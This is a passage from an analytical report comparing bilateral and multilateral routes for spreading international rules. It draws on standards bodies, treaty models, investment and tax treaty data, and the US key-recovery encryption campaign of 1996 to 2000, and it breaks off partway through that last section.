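The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards under shared rules. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and include both government agencies and private associations. National bodies that take an active part in a committee's work are its "P-members." According to ISO, all full members may vote on a draft standard, and the committee's P-members must.

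The 2026 edition of the joint rules, the *Directives* of ISO/IEC (2026), sets out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to begin | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of P-members voting, with experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No set period | Consensus in the working group |
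| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote again, with no technical changes allowed | 6 weeks | The same two conditions |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | None |

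Consensus is a weaker requirement here than at a treaty conference. There must be no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, but the rules state that such opposition is not a veto. The chair must try to resolve it but may go ahead if that fails. If the chair is unsure whether consensus exists, a two-thirds vote of P-members can settle it.

A large minority can still stop a draft. Suppose P-members vote 14 to 6 in favour, which meets the two-thirds condition, and other national bodies vote 6 to 4 in favour. The draft fails because 10 of the 30 votes, more than a quarter, are against it. Votes against a draft count only if they come with technical reasons.

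Delay mostly arises between the votes. At their default lengths, the committee, enquiry and final ballots take 26 weeks, but a committee has 36 months to reach the final draft, plus one possible extension of up to a year. It spends most of that time writing, answering every comment and circulating revised drafts. If it misses the deadline, the organisations automatically cancel the project. This prevents endless talks, but it also lets opponents win by prolonging a dispute past the deadline.

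A company has no vote and cannot submit a proposal in its own name, but it can take part in three ways. Its staff can sit on the national committee that decides how their country votes, so a multinational with engineers in ten countries may take part in ten national discussions of the same draft. The national body can also nominate company staff to the international working group, where they act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates. Finally, the company can work through a non-profit association with "liaison" status. The highest category of liaison may propose new standards and appoint experts, but may not vote.

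Companies also have a direct financial interest in what a standard contains. If following it requires using a patented invention, whoever proposed the standard must ask the patent holder to state that it is willing to negotiate worldwide licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The patent holder and licensees then negotiate the price privately.

Standards bodies differ in the roles they give states and companies. The International Telecommunication Union is a UN agency whose members are governments, but it admits companies as "sector members". The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, has no national votes.

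### How trade law gives standards legal weight

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, gives them legal weight. It requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their compulsory product rules. Governments may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as safety. If a government follows the standard for such an aim, its rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that writes its own rule may have to defend it in a dispute.

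Peru won such a dispute against the European Union in 2002. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, common in European waters. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, allowed traders to sell other species as sardines if the label added a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU should have used that standard as a basis for its rule.

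The organisation that writes the standard must also qualify. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a definition from a regional agreement as an international standard, because countries could join that agreement only by invitation. By that reasoning, a specification written by a closed group of companies would not qualify either. ISO and IEC are open to national bodies from everywhere, so a company that gets its preferred design into one of their standards gains some legal weight for it in more than 160 WTO members without lobbying each government separately. But the WTO agreement covers goods, and its application to software supplied as an online service is much less clear.

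### What one text costs compared with many deals

A company or government that wants the same promise from 50 governments needs only 50 separate agreements. Thompson and Verdier's formal model works the same way, with one founder making all the offers and bearing one negotiating cost per deal. The usual argument for forums is based on a larger number, because it assumes that every state needs an agreement with every other. For 50 states, that would take 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 separate agreements, or one common text. Thompson and Verdier make the same calculation for 100 states and get 4,950. The larger number applies to matters such as tariffs, where every pair of states has something to exchange, but not to a single promoter of a rule.

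A founder that tailors a separate deal to each state avoids paying the member surplus, the excess that a uniform offer gives to all but the most reluctant state. In the model, each state gains from an activity that harms the others, such as overfishing, and the founder pays states to cut back. The payment a state requires rises with the square of its gain, so a state that gains twice as much costs four times as much to recruit. This makes the last recruits much more expensive than the first.

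Rising costs make it sensible to mix instruments. Suppose six states would join for payments of 1, 1, 2, 2, 10 and 40, each deal costs 3 to negotiate, and the founder values each member at 20. The last state costs more than it is worth, so the founder leaves it out. It has several ways of recruiting the other five:

| Design | Payments | Negotiating costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, with 10 for every state | 50 | 3 | 53 |
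| Five separate deals | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| One text for the four cheap states, one separate deal for the fifth | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The mixed design takes the fewest resources because the founder uses the common text for states that need little persuading and negotiates a tailored deal only where tailoring greatly reduces the resources needed.

This result depends on the founder knowing what each state would accept. Otherwise, every state has a reason to claim to be the reluctant one. All five would ask for 10, and separate deals would cost 65, compared with 53 for the single text. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a uniform offer is then better, because governments sort themselves into those that accept and those that do not. A company that knows little about a government's domestic politics would face this problem more often than a foreign ministry would. The model also assumes that the founder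 has an unlimited budget, which fits a superpower better than most firms.

The model predicts one common text where deals are costly to make and police but the member surplus is small. It predicts separate deals in the opposite case, and a mixture, with more states left out, where both are large. Thompson and Verdier apply it to four sets of rules, all state-led:

| Field | Cost of making and policing deals | Member surplus | Prediction | What states built |
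|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | Low | High | Separate deals | A large network of bilateral treaties |
| Human rights | High | Low | One text | UN covenants and conventions |
| Climate | High | High | Mixture | Common treaties with different duties for different states |
| Trade | High | High | Mixture | The WTO plus bilateral and regional agreements |

Investment deals are easy to negotiate because governments start from a standard template, and easy to police because the foreign company affected notices a violation at once. Human rights abuses are hard to observe, and governments treat the issue as one of principle, which rules out much of the usual trading of concessions. Because these abuses do relatively little direct harm to other states, the founders of a human rights treaty are unwilling to offer much to attract members. In the climate talks, the European Union won over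 Japan, Canada and Russia by letting them count more of the carbon that their forests and soils absorb towards their targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and all three then ratified it.

The model fits the four cases well, but four is a small number, and Thompson and Verdier assigned the "high" and "low" scores themselves, in a field where they admit that such costs are hard to measure. They also concede that one prediction is only partly right. The model predicted that the trade rules would leave out many states, but more than three-quarters of all states had joined. The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not fit the model easily either. Nearly every state joined, although the costs of cutting emissions still varied widely, because governments could set their own targets. This form of tailoring leaves the promoter with much less say over the rule.

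### Threats and bribes inside a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the clearest example of a rule made through both one-on-one persuasion and multilateral negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union led the campaign for it. Verdier divides the other states into three groups by how much they stood to lose by giving up nuclear weapons.

The treaty alone was enough for the first group. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had little wish for a bomb and gained access to civilian nuclear technology by joining. For a second group, the superpowers added private deals. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Ukraine, Belarus and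 Kazakhstan joined after American mediation and financial help. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had the most to lose by joining, never did, and the superpowers tried to make staying out harder by restricting nuclear supplies.

In Verdier's model, rewards and penalties substitute for each other. Suppose a country values having a bomb when its rival has none at 10, and building one costs 4, so it gains 6 by arming. If staying out of the treaty would bring a sanction worth 2, a reward of 4 is enough to make the country join. A sanction of 3 would lower the reward needed to 3.

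The country must also have no reason to join and then cheat. A country that cheats gains 6 from arming and keeps the reward unless inspectors catch it. If they catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 8 to make honesty the better choice. If they catch 80 per cent, a penalty of 3.5 is enough. Verdier assumes that the threats are credible, but the superpowers had to make sacrifices to build the reputation that made their threats credible.

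The private deals changed what a country received for accepting the rule, but not the rule itself. South Korea accepted the same ban as Mexico. In the Kyoto talks, by contrast, the concessions to Japan, Canada and Russia weakened those countries' obligations. A promoter can therefore add bilateral deals to a multilateral text without diluting it, provided it can offer something other than weaker obligations. Washington offered troops, fuel and money, a range that no company can match.

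### Uniform rules in practice

Lawyers often prefer multilateral treaties because they promise one law for everyone, but Blum finds that they deliver less uniformity than their supporters expect. Her footnotes list the number of parties to 258 treaties that were in force and deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Of these, 138 had at most 64 parties, a third of the UN's members at the time, so more than half had not reached Finnemore and Sikkink's suggested tipping point. The figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the Secretary-General also keeps regional treaties that were never open to all states.

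Reservations make the law even less uniform. If one state excludes a clause and some of the others object, different pairs of members end up with different obligations, and the common treaty works like a set of bilateral ones. Separate treaties can also set competing rules on the same subject. Blum compares the 1997 ban on land mines, which then had 156 parties, with an older set of rules that restricts mines but allows their use. The 87 parties to the older rules included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, all major producers that refused the ban. Whether a state could lawfully lay a mine could therefore depend on which treaties it had joined.

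Bilateral treaties do not guarantee uniform rules, and Blum considers this a strength where values differ. Two governments can choose their own balance between, say, protecting foreign investors and protecting workers, and each can choose a different balance with its next partner. She suggests that states comply with tailored agreements more readily because they feel the terms are theirs. That is plausible, but she offers no data for it.

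Formally equal terms can be misleading in both bilateral and multilateral agreements. In 2004, for example, the United States and Liberia gave each other the right to stop and search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, but Liberia had no navy to carry out such searches.

### The case for and against forums

Supporters of multilateral forums often begin with legitimacy. Every state can usually attend, each has one vote, and weak states can form coalitions that would be impossible in separate talks. At the WTO meeting in Cancún in 2003, more than twenty poorer countries blocked a proposed agreement on investment. Blum thinks their victory may have been hollow, since they then had to negotiate with the richer countries one by one. She also points out that a state can help to write a treaty, vote for it and never ratify it. Other governments can therefore infer from a forum's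 approval that many states found the text acceptable, but this is weaker evidence than a state's decision to be bound by it.

Package deals are a stronger argument for multilateral forums. If A wants a concession from B, B wants one from C, and C wants one from A, no pair can make a bargain, but all three together can. Intellectual property rules spread in a similar way. The obvious place to negotiate them was the World Intellectual Property Organization, a specialised UN agency, but the countries that held most patents moved the issue into world trade talks because the trade system offered better enforcement, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal note in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. Governments there could also trade concessions on patents for access to markets. Blum replies that packages and side payments are simpler to arrange between two parties. Both points are right.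 A larger forum helps when no two governments can make a bargain alone, but it adds nothing when each has what the other wants.

A forum also lets a state make its promise depend on promises by third parties. Sweden had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and its prime minister told the United States that his country's choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired the bomb. A treaty covering both Sweden and West Germany could have settled that question, but an American promise to Sweden could not. Reciprocity cannot enforce a treaty when a breach harms nobody abroad. If one government tortures its citizens, another can hardly punish it by torturing its own, which is one reason Thompson and Verdier expect human rights treaties to rely on publicity and shame.

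Members of a forum can share the cost of inspectors. In Verdier's model, a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating when detection is more likely. Shared monitoring matters most for conduct that states can hide, and less where an injured party can see the breach for itself, as foreign investors can.

Critics say that a text everyone accepts will require little of anyone. Thompson and Verdier agree that the uniform part of a regime tends to be shallow, because deepening it makes every member harder to persuade at the same time. States can respond by adding deeper commitments later or among fewer parties. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no binding cuts in harmful chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The states behind the land mine ban took the second course, accepting the absence of the main producers to get a complete prohibition.

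A more serious weakness is that one state can block decisions in a body that works by consensus. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body by refusing to approve new members. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal, and this shortage also weakens the legal force of standards. Promoters of a proposal can respond by moving to another forum, as Australia did with the test ban, or by choosing one that votes, such as ISO or IEC. A vote can adopt a text, but neither a vote nor bilateral talks can make an unwilling state join a treaty.

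Forums can also be slow to produce a rule and to adapt afterwards. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Germany and Japan still had only modest roles in the UN because they could not undo the decision of 1944–45 to exclude them from the Security Council. How long a treaty takes to enter into force depends heavily on what it requires. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for industrialised countries, took more than seven years, from December 1997 to February 2005. The Paris Agreement, which let each government choose its own target, took less than eleven months. Both needed 55 parties and a 55 per cent share of emissions, though they measured that share differently.

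## Speed and staying power in investment, tax and treaty data

Few promoters have tried to spread the same technology norm by both routes, so there is little data for comparing them. Investment and tax provide much more. Their rules do not concern technology, but governments have signed thousands of treaties with known dates in these fields, and in both they pursued similar content through separate deals and through a common text. This removes part of the selection problem, because the subject stays the same while the route changes. Governments led all of these campaigns. Companies gained rights from the investment treaties and lobbied over them, but signed none.

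### How investment treaties spread

In a bilateral investment treaty, two countries each agree to protect companies from the other that invest on their territory. The treaty typically promises these companies the same treatment as local firms, compensation if the government takes their property, and freedom to send profits home. A company that thinks the host government has broken the treaty can take it to international arbitration without its own government's approval.

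Poorer countries had resisted such rules together. The United States insisted on "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation for seized property, but in 1962 the UN General Assembly called only for "appropriate" compensation, and its 1974 charter on states' economic rights left disputes to the courts of the state that had taken the property. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) tries to explain why many of the same governments then accepted stricter terms in separate treaties. West Germany signed the first of these treaties in 1959, with Pakistan and the Dominican Republic, and 46 more between 1962 and 1972. The United States held back until 1981, possibly because it still hoped for a multilateral approach.

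| Period | Bilateral investment treaties signed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 71 | 7 |
| 1970s | 93 | 9 |
| 1980s | 220 | 22 |
| 1990s | 1,472 | 147 |
| 2001–2005 | 594 | 119 |
| 2006–2010 | 373 | 75 |
| 2011–2015 | 178 | 36 |
| 2016–2020 | 147 | 29 |
| 2021–2025 | 82 | 16 |

The counts through 1999 are calculated from the running totals in *Bilateral Investment Treaties 1959-1999* (2000), a survey by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Later counts come from UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Neither series covers 2000.

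How quickly bilateral investment treaties spread depends on the measure. By the end of 1969, 48 countries had signed at least one. That was more than a third of the UN's 126 members, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point, but the rush to sign began only in the late 1980s. By the end of 1999, nearly every country had signed at least one, 173 in all, but their 1,857 treaties linked only about one in eight of the 14,878 possible pairs among them and left most investment between countries uncovered.

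At first the richer country usually proposed the treaty, to protect its companies abroad. Later many poorer countries took the initiative, and by the end of 1999 they had signed 476 treaties among themselves. International organisations helped by bringing negotiators together. In June 2000 UNCTAD gathered eleven countries in Sapporo, Japan, where they finalised 22 treaties. At meetings like this, governments always chose a series of bilateral treaties over one common text.

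### The multilateral agreement that failed

In May 1995 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began to negotiate a Multilateral Agreement on Investment that other countries could join. They planned to finish in two years, but by April 1998 they had missed that deadline and were about to miss a second. OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998), a report by the chairman of the talks, presented draft texts on most of the essential points, many of them modelled on bilateral treaties. Ministers ordered a six-month pause. France withdrew in October, and the talks ended without an agreement on 3 December 1998. At the average pace of the 1990s, governments would have signed roughly 500 bilateral treaties during the negotiations.

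The chairman's report shows that the members had not settled how to treat culture, subsidies, health and social services, national security, or the rights of indigenous peoples. Some doubted that investors should be able to sue a country for refusing them entry. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, blames an agenda that was too wide and ambitious, and a campaign by non-governmental organisations that used the internet to coordinate across countries. Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department, favoured opening up investment and thought the campaigners greatly exaggerated the danger. On his account, they nevertheless turned an obscure negotiation into a vote-loser. Business support also faded as companies saw that any text the members could agree on would achieve little.

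The comparison with bilateral treaties is fair on content but less fair on which governments were being asked to agree. At the end of 1999, developed countries had only eleven bilateral investment treaties with each other and relied instead on older OECD rules. The multilateral draft therefore required rich governments to accept obligations to each other that they had mostly asked of poorer countries. It also went beyond protecting investments to opening up sectors. A bilateral treaty between Switzerland and Togo raised no such difficulties for Swiss politicians and was too minor to draw protests, whereas opponents of the OECD text could focus on a single document.

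### Why so many governments signed

Elkins and colleagues tested whether governments signed treaties because their rivals had. They followed pairs of countries, one richer (the "home" of investors) and one poorer (the "host"), from 1958 to the start of 2000, leaving out pairs in which both were rich. Their main model covers 6,781 pairs and 1,125 treaties. It estimates how each factor changed the chance that a pair without a treaty would sign one in a given year.

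For each host, they calculated how many treaties other hosts had in force the year before, giving more weight to those that competed with it most closely. They measured competition in three ways. Each additional treaty among a host's rivals, on average, raised its chance of signing by:

- 5 per cent, when rivals were countries that exported to the same markets;
- 11 per cent, when they were countries that exported the same goods;
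- 4 per cent, when they were countries with similar schooling and infrastructure.

These effects compound, so at 11 per cent per treaty, ten more treaties among its rivals would make a country nearly three times as likely to sign in a given year. After forty years, a country whose rivals averaged fifteen treaties was almost 20 percentage points more likely to have signed than one whose rivals had none.

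Other results support competition as the cause. Countries that export minerals and fuel face less competition for investment, because a copper mine has to be where the copper is, while a car-parts factory can go almost anywhere. These countries were less likely to sign, although investors in mines have the most to fear from seizure. Treaties signed by countries with the same language, religion or former coloniser had no effect on a country's chance of signing, which is evidence against simple imitation of cultural peers. Borrowing from the International Monetary Fund raised the chance of signing by about 40 per cent, so some governments may have signed under pressure.

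The study is observational, and Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slightly overstate the influence of rivals. It also cannot explain some treaties between very poor countries with little capital to invest in each other. It does not show that the treaties attracted investment, and the evidence on that was mixed. Its main result still fits divide and conquer, in which each signature increases the disadvantage of staying out, although in this case no single promoter had to plan the sequence.

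The Caribbean shows how hard it was for governments to keep to a common position. The members of CARICOM, a regional bloc, adopted guidelines for negotiating investment treaties, under which each would retain the right to nationalise property and set the compensation itself. One member, Jamaica, then signed treaties with Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the United States, among others, on terms that broke the guidelines.

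#### Signing without reading closely

Competition explains why a government would want a treaty, but not whether its officials understood it. Poulsen's doctoral thesis, *Sacrificing sovereignty by chance* (2011), drew on statistics, archives and more than a hundred interviews with decision-makers, and found that few developing countries had carefully weighed the costs and benefits. Many officials overestimated the investment the treaties would bring and regarded them as "tokens of goodwill". Often they learned that investors could enforce the treaties only after the first claim had arrived. *When the claim hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2013) reached a similar conclusion about governments that ignored the risks until an investor sued them.

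Some developing countries were exceptions and were very well equipped to negotiate, Lauge Poulsen said in *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*, published by IISD, a research institute that advises governments on investment treaties. He also noted that officials in rich countries had underestimated how broadly arbitrators would read vague clauses. Few investors brought claims in the 1980s and 1990s, so governments had little experience to learn from. By the end of 2025 there were 1,463 known claims, and about 80 per cent of that year's new cases were against developing countries.

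Poulsen presents his findings as a challenge to the usual explanations of how such policies spread, but they are compatible with competition between countries. A finance minister who sees a neighbour sign a treaty may hurry to match it because nobody has checked what it does. If Poulsen is right, many governments followed others that had not studied the treaties either, so this was not a persuasion cascade of the kind Caillaud and Tirole describe. The treaties spread quickly partly because governments did not examine them, and the costs appeared years later.

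### Ending and rewriting investment treaties

By the end of 2025, governments had ended at least 600 investment agreements, roughly one in seven of those ever signed. This count includes bilateral treaties and wider trade agreements with investment chapters. At least 2,661 agreements were in force, and about 700 more had been signed but were not in force, so slow ratification affects separate deals too. Brazil had signed ten bilateral treaties by the late 1990s, and none had entered into force.

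In 2017, terminations of investment treaties outnumbered new agreements for the first time, according to UNCTAD figures reported by Third World Network (2018). Terminations peaked in 2020–2022, when EU members ended their treaties with one another. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that the arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia conflicted with EU law. In May 2020, 23 members signed a single agreement ending more than a hundred treaties that had been negotiated separately over decades.

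Terminations have since slowed, to four in 2024 and nine in 2025. Of those nine, a new agreement replaced three, one party unilaterally ended three, both parties agreed to end two, and one expired. Many treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten years or more after they end. India responded to an award that an investor won against it in 2011 by drafting a narrower model treaty and giving notice to end most of its old treaties.

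Governments have changed what they put into new investment agreements. Rules to protect investments appeared in 98 per cent of agreements signed up to 2010, compared with 62 per cent of those signed in 2021–2025. The share with rules that make investing easier, such as simpler permits, rose from 14 to 77 per cent. Existing treaties have changed far less. About 65 per cent of known arbitration cases rest on treaties from the 1990s and only 4 per cent on treaties from 2010 or later, partly because the older treaties are more numerous and have had longer to produce disputes. UNCTAD (2025) describes reform as still peripheral to the system as a whole.

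Blum's point that bilateral deals are easy to revise therefore holds for a single treaty, but a country with sixty treaties has to persuade sixty partners to revise them all, and few ministries have the staff to do that. Much of the network survives through inertia, and a treaty can stay in force long after the government that signed it has stopped supporting it.

### Tax: a bilateral network with a multilateral amendment

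#### Why tax treaties are bilateral

Suppose a company based in country A earns 100 in country B, and each country taxes profits at 25 per cent. If both tax the income in full, the company keeps 50. Under a typical treaty, A subtracts the tax paid in B from the tax it charges, so the company keeps 75 and A gives up 25 in revenue. That hardly matters to A if B's companies earn just as much in A, because B gives up the same amount. But if investment flows only from A to B, only A loses revenue, and it will want something in return, such as a lower tax on dividends leaving B. Each pair of countries therefore has to negotiate its own terms.

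Rixen and Rohlfing's *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* explains the web of bilateral tax treaties by contrasting tax with trade. Both involve the problem of dividing the gains, but trade also has a free-rider problem, which pushed it towards a common agreement. If A cuts its steel tariff in return for a concession from B, and has to give every country the same tariff, steelmakers in C benefit although C has conceded nothing. A multilateral agreement can prevent this. Tax relief between A and B gives C nothing, so there is no free-riding to prevent.

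They also found that the bargaining was never purely bilateral, because governments negotiated common models for tax treaties. The League of Nations published model treaties in 1928, and the OECD issued a draft in 1963. Two governments can start from the current model, negotiate a few clauses and keep the rest. The models for investment treaties, by contrast, came mostly from individual capital-exporting countries.

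#### One convention, 1,600 treaties

The tax treaty network had a weakness that no two governments could fix alone. A company from country C could set up a shell company in country A to claim the benefits of A's treaty with country B. If B tightened that treaty, the company could move the shell to another country that had a generous treaty with B. Governments wanted to protect the whole network against such abuse at once.

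Working under a mandate from the G20, more than a hundred countries and jurisdictions completed a convention for this purpose, usually called the Multilateral Instrument, on 24 November 2016. As Alschner explains in *Shifting Design Paradigms*, it changes how the bilateral treaties apply but does not replace them. Every party must accept certain minimum standards, including one against treaty abuse. Each party may refuse most of the other provisions, and some, such as binding arbitration, apply only to parties that choose them. Each government also lists the treaties it wants the convention to cover, and a treaty changes only if both of its parties have listed it.

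Negotiators finished the convention's text in about eighteen months, and it entered into force in July 2018 because it needed only five ratifications. Wider adoption took much longer. Alschner counted 98 signatories and 43 ratifications in 2020. Argentina signed on the first day, in June 2017, but did not ratify until September 2025. Montenegro became the 91st jurisdiction to ratify in May 2026, according to KPMG's *OECD* (2026). Regfollower, a tax news service, reported that the convention had by then modified more than 1,600 treaties and would modify about 400 more once the remaining signatories ratified.

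The convention took one negotiation and 91 ratifications, whereas amending 1,600 treaties separately would have taken 1,600 negotiations and 3,200 ratifications. In Thompson and Verdier's model, saving this much negotiation favours a common text, and the optional clauses avoid the burden of uniform terms.

This flexibility has drawbacks. To find out which rules apply between two countries, a tax adviser has to read their treaty, the convention and both governments' lists of choices together, and the OECD built a database to help. The United States has not signed, so the convention does not change its treaties. The flexibility also lets governments commit gradually. Germany at first applied the convention to only some of its treaties, then passed a law in June 2026 that extended it to many more.

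The OECD asked governments to accept a new and demanding common text in its investment agreement, while its tax convention required a minimum and left them free to refuse much of the rest. The tax convention also came after decades of bilateral treaties had made the basic rules routine. In 2019 Colombia proposed that governments reform investment arbitration with an instrument modelled on the tax convention.

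### Do treaties work, and do states leave them?

A treaty can last without achieving its aims. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 strongest. They found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance, which consistently worked. In other fields, such as human rights, the environment and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. Where treaties did have effects, these seemed to come more from social pressure and changing norms than from slow legal processes.

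These results are averages, which can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The underlying studies also face the selection problem. The synthesis compares having a treaty with having none, so it cannot show whether separate deals or common texts work better. It does show that investment and tax are unusually favourable areas for treaties. Their treaties fall within or close to the group that works, and investors can enforce investment treaties themselves.

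Withdrawal is a cruder test of durability but easier to observe. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 cases of a state leaving one, or roughly three a year in total. Nationalist governments were not the main driver. States more often left when they had lost power, when their preferences had drifted from those of other members, or when other states had already left.

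The United States has since left many more bodies at once than any state in that record. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it out of the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, and both exits took effect in January 2026. Its departure from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body, takes effect on 31 December 2026. On 7 January 2026 the president ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, 31 of them linked to the UN. These included the UN's 1992 climate convention and two groups that work on digital technology: the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity, and the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments cooperate to protect human rights online.

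American membership has often changed with elections. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, and it has left and rejoined UNESCO twice. The agreements survived these exits, and no other party left the Paris Agreement during the first American absence. But other countries may copy an exit. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States in leaving the World Health Organization.

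The effect of an exit depends on how the agreements are structured. If a hundred states join one treaty, they form 4,950 pairs with mutual obligations. If one state then leaves, 99 pairs lose those obligations and 4,851 keep them. If one promoter instead signs separate agreements with 99 governments, a government's exit ends only one agreement, but the promoter's exit leaves no obligations in place, because the 99 governments never promised one another anything. Benvenisti, in *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism*, suggests that powerful states favour multilateral bodies while they control them and turn to bilateral deals when that control weakens.

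The investment treaty network is sturdier than this because it has many centres. Germany could cancel all its treaties without affecting those between France and Egypt.

### How far the figures apply to technology

The strongest evidence for fast bilateral spread comes from investment treaties, which host governments signed to attract capital. When a rival signed, a government had more reason to sign too. Many technology norms instead restrict companies. If a country's neighbours limit face recognition or require AI developers to test their models, its government may gain investment by refusing to follow. Rivalry then slows the norm's spread, and a promoter who relied on treaty figures from the 1990s would expect too much. The investment record is a better guide for rules that offer access to something, such as trusted status for data transfers, because countries that stay out are at a disadvantage.

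The figures are even less informative about norms that companies lead. States signed every agreement in these data, and almost all were binding treaties with ratification, notice periods and, in many cases, arbitration. A memorandum between a company and a ministry has none of these, so the survival of a 1995 investment treaty is no evidence that such a memorandum will last. The investment rules also aged well because a factory needs much the same protection now as it did then, whereas a rule that specifies the length of an encryption key can become useless within a few years, even if every party follows it.

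Of these findings, Poulsen's probably applies best to technology norms. The officials he studied faced a technical subject, a standard text and a promise of investment, and many signed before they understood what they were accepting. Officials negotiating over a new technology face the same conditions, usually with less precedent to consult.

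## Encryption: the American campaign for key recovery, 1996 to 2000

Between 1996 and 2000 the United States tried to persuade other governments that makers of strong encryption should leave police a way to read encrypted messages. It took this proposal to individual governments, to the OECD and to a group of states that coordinates export controls, so it used both bilateral and multilateral routes for the same subject. Governments led the campaign on both routes. American technology companies mostly opposed it and lobbied in Washington.

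### How export controls and key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. If the procedure is sound, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another, so longer keys are safer. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

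Americans could use any encryption at home, but US export law treated most encryption products as munitions. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) describes how officials routinely cleared products with keys of up to 40 bits and generally refused stronger ones, except for favoured uses such as banking. Netscape's browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its export version. Many firms preferred to make one version, so they sold weak encryption to Americans too. American companies also dominated the world software market, so US export rules kept strong encryption out of other countries without those countries having to ban it.

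Officials expected this arrangement to break down as encryption spread, and in 1993 they proposed key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. The first version was the Clipper chip, for telephones. It worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves, and two federal agencies held one each.
2. When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each also sent the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
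3. Police with a wiretap warrant recorded the call and read the serial number, using a special device.
4. They then asked both agencies for their halves of the permanent key, put them together, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Few people bought Clipper phones. In July 1996 the government offered a new version in which private companies would hold the keys, and began calling it key recovery. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, later recalled that officials marketed it as something everyone would want because people lose their keys.

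### Why one country could not do it alone

A rule that covered only American products would have sent foreign buyers, including criminals, to the many other suppliers. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an American trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (Shehadeh, 1999) reports a later count of 805 foreign products from 35 countries by May 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. The first count came from firms that wanted the controls lifted, and neither count measured how good the products were or how many people used them. But some sold well. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, added strong encryption to American browsers, and a committee advising the US president reported in 1998 that Brokat held half of Europe's internet banking market.

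Key recovery also required deciding who would hold the keys. *The International Scope of Cryptography Policy*, an appendix to a 1996 report that Congress had ordered from the National Research Council, considers three arrangements. The United States could hold the keys to all American products, wherever people used them, each government could hold the keys of its own people, or both the United States and the foreign government could have access. The first and third would have exposed the citizens of allied countries to American surveillance, and the committee could hardly imagine a close ally agreeing to that in public. The second would have respected each country's sovereignty, but American police would have needed foreign help to read foreign messages. The committee thought that bilateral agreements could provide this help, as they already did in other police matters. American spies would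 have gained little from the second arrangement, since they could not ask a hostile government for its citizens' keys.

The committee expected a worldwide system to need a core group of economically powerful countries. Other countries would then have to follow the group's standards or lose encrypted communication with its members, much as in a divide-and-conquer strategy. But until such a group existed, a country could help its own firms by refusing key recovery.

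### David Aaron's instructions

President Clinton appointed David Aaron special envoy for cryptography on 15 November 1996. Aaron was already the American ambassador to the OECD, so one diplomat promoted key recovery both to individual governments and at the OECD. The OECD's work on encryption had begun as an American project. *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography* (Baker, 1996) describes the first expert meeting, held in Paris in December 1995, as "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers". Stewart Baker had been general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and served on the American delegation to the OECD talks.

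The US State Department's *US Encryption Initiative* (1996) is a cable of 22 November with Aaron's instructions, now declassified. They told him to:

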